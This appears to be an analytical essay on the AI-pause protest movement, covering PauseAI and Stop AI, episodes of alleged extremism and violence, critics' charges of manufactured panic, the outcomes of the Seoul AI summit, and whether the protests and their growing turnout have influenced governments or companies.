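Some people who shared PauseAI's fears thought its protests were too well behaved. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in the group, wanted it to take up illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces Stop AI to an online hashtag, "No AGI", which was also the name of the group that had joined PauseAI outside OpenAI that February.

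Stop AI was willing to break the law, unlike PauseAI. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, another leading AI company. In November someone from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman to serve him a subpoena for the protesters' trial. The incident made national news. PauseAI's May 2024 protest outside OpenAI had received only a few lines in a news story about a product, so the case for breaking the law to get attention has some merit.

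That same month, Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group warned the authorities and AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Goldman identified the man as Kirchner, who was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and has always been committed to nonviolence. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group began, though Transformer noted that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man accused of the threats.

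On 10 April 2026 an attacker tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco, and reporters questioned PauseAI and Stop AI. The 20-year-old suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum if speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI explicitly prohibits violence, vets its volunteers and wants "democratic change through democratic means".

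Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Her example was a 2024 documentary in which the podcaster John Sherman interviews Elmore about how little time may be left. Transformer reported that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, hired Sherman in 2025 and soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk.

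Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it was easy to conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force, and wrong to blame violence on the mere fact that campaigners exist. He said the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's new leaders, similarly argued that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

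One suspect's case can't establish how PauseAI's message affects people. His two years on the group's server show that he had heard the message, but not that it moved him to act or that he would have been calmer without it. PauseAI could choose its words more carefully, but most of the alarm comes from the claim that AI may kill everyone, and a group that believes this can't say so without frightening some people.

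### The charge of manufactured panic

By September 2026 some critics were asking who was behind the protests rather than whether a pause would work. The AI industry had also changed its public position. A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him to varying degrees. Amodei also wanted the government to waive antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. Gazetteer SF's *What should we make of the AI doomsday campaign?* (2026) reported that people on both the left and the right began to talk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Theories about coordinated media campaigns and Chinese psychological operations spread online.

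President Trump, who had been considering controls in July, now called AI risk a hoax. He said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Basu (2026) used his declaration "I am the Hoax Buster" as a headline.

Two days after those reports, on 17 September, protesters marched in San Francisco from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall, where they wanted officials to declare an emergency over AI. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters. On the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, compared their warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria"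 that she blamed on the left and the media. Welborn (2026) posted an extract on Hot Air, another conservative site, in which Eastman wrote that the "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" suggested "something other than a grassroots movement."

T-shirts are poor evidence of a paid crowd, since any club can order them, and about two dozen people is a small turnout for a crowd somebody paid for. PauseAI's funding is a better subject for questions. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. That makes PauseAI more organised than a spontaneous uprising, but a grant to an organisation doesn't make its volunteers insincere.

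The suspicion about regulatory capture has slightly more basis, because PauseAI has used the idea as a selling point. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, the group tells companies that regulation can benefit them in the long run, for example through regulatory capture and by putting competitors at a disadvantage. It adds that campaigners must therefore make sure nobody lifts a pause before it is safe. But PauseAI wants to stop companies from training their next models, which is not what a company seeking acceptable rules is asking for.

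## What the summit agreed and whether the protests mattered

The summit produced voluntary promises from 16 AI companies, a declaration by national leaders, a plan to link AI safety institutes, and a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. Governments did not begin treaty talks, and no company had to stop training AI models.

### What came out of Seoul

The companies' promises came closest to what the protesters wanted. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies including Google and OpenAI agreed to test their most capable models for severe risks before releasing them. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

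A company that kept this last promise might have to pause. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, and the commitments contain no penalty for continuing past it. PauseAI wanted governments to set one limit for everyone and enforce it before training began.

PauseAI was unimpressed by the summit. It noted in its account that companies would now publish their safety policies, but added that "previous voluntary commitments were ignored." That was a little overstated, but the group had reason for doubt. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked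 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where the London protesters had stood eight days earlier, when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves."

The leaders promised less than PauseAI had asked for. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, adds a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for AI safety science. Its members would be AI safety institutes and similar public bodies, which test models and study how to make them safer. They might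 share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and write tests together. PauseAI had wanted an agency that could refuse permission for a training run, and the annex does not give the network that power.

The network of AI safety institutes did at least form. CSIS counted it among the summit's substantive results, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had all announced institutes of their own. Its members arranged to meet in San Francisco that November. PauseAI called China's absence from the network a missed opportunity. CSIS also saw some merit in the complaint that the hosts had diluted the summit by adding innovation and inclusivity to an agenda that had been about safety.

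On the second day, the ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks and to support further editions of an international scientific report on AI safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, though this could be useful groundwork for one, since negotiators would need to agree on what counts as too dangerous.

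The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists Canada and the Netherlands among its 27 countries. Reuters had reported in late April that both governments had declined to attend. They may have changed their minds or joined remotely. PauseAI had protested partly to get reluctant ministers to attend, but it doesn't seem to have claimed these two countries as successes. Brazil and Norway, where supporters also protested on 13 May, are not on the list.

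### Five weeks after the first protest

PauseAI hints most strongly at its own influence when it discusses the first AI summit rather than the one in Seoul. It writes that its primary goal was to convince one government to organise a summit, and that Britain announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest."

The gap was probably even shorter. PauseAI's own list records a protest outside Google DeepMind in London on 19 May 2023, and the British government announced the summit less than three weeks later, on 7 June. That makes influence less likely, because a government needs time to plan such an event. The first British protest was also tiny. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, took part.

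The timing can't show whether protests led the government to call a summit, because the open letter and the statement on extinction risk had also caused alarm that spring. That alarm could have separately led Stewart and Miller to protest and the government to call one. A minister's recollection or an internal email would be better evidence. So would a pattern of governments acting after PauseAI protests, but in Brussels the group had specifically asked the EU to organise a summit, and the EU didn't.

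There is even less evidence for May 2024. No remark by a minister or official about the protests has surfaced. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister at the department the London protesters had targeted, reported to the House of Commons on 23 May. He began by saying the Seoul summit built on the legacy of Bletchley, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers rarely credit demonstrators, so their silence is only weak evidence that the protests had no effect. But the protests took place eight days before the summit opened, and by then officials had probably drafted most of what their ministers would agree to.

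### Does it matter how many people turn up?

Wouters and Walgrave studied this question in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments television news items about a demonstration, and varied the size of the crowd and how united, committed and respectable the protesters seemed. Because politicians saw different versions of the same event, the researchers could separate the effect of each detail from the politicians' existing opinions.

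In the experiment, a protest's size and unity mattered most. Politicians who saw a larger or more united protest thought the issue more important, moved closer to the protesters' position and said they were readier to act. PauseAI's supporters in London were fairly united behind a single demand, but there were only 20 of them. The experiment also guaranteed that every politician saw the protest, and it measured their responses straight afterwards, which may not last until a vote.

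In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Madestam and colleagues studied how rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009 by the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, affected real votes. They compared places where it rained that day with places where it didn't, because rain keeps some people at home but should have little other effect on an election a year and a half later. Simply comparing large and small rallies would be misleading, because a popular cause would attract crowds and win votes even if the rallies had no effect.

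More people came where the weather was good, and the movement was stronger there afterwards. Republicans also won more votes in those places in the 2010 elections, and the researchers estimated that each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress responded to large protests in their districts by voting more conservatively.

That estimate does not apply to London in 2024. Hundreds of thousands of people attended the Tea Party rallies, whereas London had 20 protesters. If each of them had changed ten votes, that would have been 200 votes in all of Britain. Tea Party supporters also had a party to vote for, while PauseAI wanted a treaty between many governments. The finding most likely to apply to PauseAI is that a well-attended early event made the movement stronger later. Organising protests in thirteen countries may have given PauseAI experience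 and contacts that it used afterwards, though nobody has measured this.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

The Seoul commitments did give PauseAI something to hold companies to. On 29 August 2025, its British branch published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, accusing the company of breaking the commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, including MPs, peers, two bishops and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, also signed.

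The complaint was about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, which had the letter before publication, Google published a model card, a document describing the model and its testing, 22 days after the release. The card contained little about safety. On 28 April the company added a 17-page account of specific evaluations. Google mentioned outside testers in it but did not name them, so readers could not tell if the government's AI Security Institute had been involved.

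A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public promises, including those it made in Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked the model. Google named three of those testers but said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

Google had earlier said that the March release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the full launch. But within days it had given the model to all its free users. The letter argued that anything the public can use has been deployed, which is surely how most people would understand "deployed".

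Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on how one reads the loosely worded commitments. Companies agreed to use outside evaluators "as appropriate" and to disclose how governments are involved, "if at all", so a company could leave the institute out of testing before a release and still claim to comply. Google also would not say for months who had tested the model, which is harder to defend because the companies had promised to be open about that.

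The letter asked for a common-sense definition of deployment, a timetable for safety reports, and the names of testers with the dates of their tests. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that other signatories had also fallen short on disclosure. Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider that a frontier model. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK had singled out Google because it was nearby, and that voluntary commitments "are just not working."

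A couple of months later Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. PauseAI UK has drawn attention to this. The sequence suggests the letter may have had an effect, but as with the five weeks in 2023, the timing alone doesn't prove it. The letter's effect on politicians is easier to trace. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign, and several who signed later spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that the group helped to organise. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled an amendment that PauseAI UK had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. None of these efforts was a street protest or called for a pause.

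### Bigger marches, mostly in London

PauseAI's next international protest came in February 2025, around the summit in Paris. The French hosts had renamed it the AI Action Summit and made safety one of five topics. PauseAI's announcement *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* mentions 17 other protests planned around the world, which would be four more than DailyAI's count for May 2024. No overall headcount has surfaced. The London protest was small, and Miller later said he had been busy and had put much less work into it than usual.

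In June 2025 a few dozen people protested at Google DeepMind in London, according to Transformer. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI marched through King's Cross with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with the harms AI already causes. The march had about 300 people at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", far more than either figure.

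That September, news of AI agents hacking companies and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups within days, Foot reported. PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin, which Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) called one of the first of its kind in Germany. This suggests that the Berlin protest planned for May 2024, if it went ahead, had left little impression.

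On 21 November 2026 PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, reported about 1,000 people. Mills's (2026) *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* repeated the figure, but neither article identifies who counted. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, is the better source and reports only "hundreds". A figure in the high hundreds would fit all three reports, but "hundreds" is safer.

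After the February 2026 march, PauseAI UK estimated that attendance at its protests was doubling about every seven months. A critic objected that February 2025 did not fit the trend and that the 2026 crowd came from two organisations. He also calculated that at that rate only about 10,000 people would be marching by early 2029. In one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios, a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a pause.

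Miller largely conceded the point about precision. He said nobody should take seven months as an exact figure, and that he meant only that the protests were growing at an increasing rate. But he thought counting just half of the February crowd, about 150 people, was too strict, because many had come for both groups.

The answer varies a good deal with the counts used:

| Earlier London protest | Later London protest | Implied doubling time |
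|---|---|---|
| 20 people, May 2024 | 150 people, February 2026 (half the crowd) | 7.4 months |
| 20 people, May 2024 | 300 people, February 2026 | 5.5 months |
| 300 people, February 2026 | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 5.0 months |
| 500 people, February 2026 | 1,000 people, November 2026 | 8.7 months |
| 300 people, February 2026 | 500 people, November 2026 (a low reading of "hundreds") | 11.9 months |

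A doubling time of seven months therefore describes London's turnout reasonably well so far, but it is a poor basis for a forecast. Miller himself said that turnout depends on how much work organisers put in, and the surge in September followed a week of frightening news. Neither organisers' work nor news of that kind can be relied on to double every seven months.

Turnout in San Francisco has not clearly grown in this way since May 2024. About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI on 20 October 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). As in May 2024, local turnout was small but the protest was part of a much wider action, this time a walkout in 50 American cities and college campuses. The organiser was not PauseAI but Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded. Some of the signs were about the water that data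 centres use.

### Has any government called for a pause?

There is no sign that any government has called for talks on a pause since Seoul. In Britain, lawmakers came closest. In September 2026 more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also called for an AI law and an independent regulator, Anadolu Ajansı reported. The government has spoken of binding controls on the companies building the most powerful models, but in October the House of Commons Library noted that Britain still had no law specifically on AI, according to CiudadCCS. In the United States, President Trump was calling AI risk a hoax.

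The companies have moved further than the governments. PauseAI had asked them to publicly support a pause, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive and his main rivals backed a slowdown, which goes some way towards that. But they spoke up days after Coxon's resignation, which is more likely to have prompted them than PauseAI's street protests.
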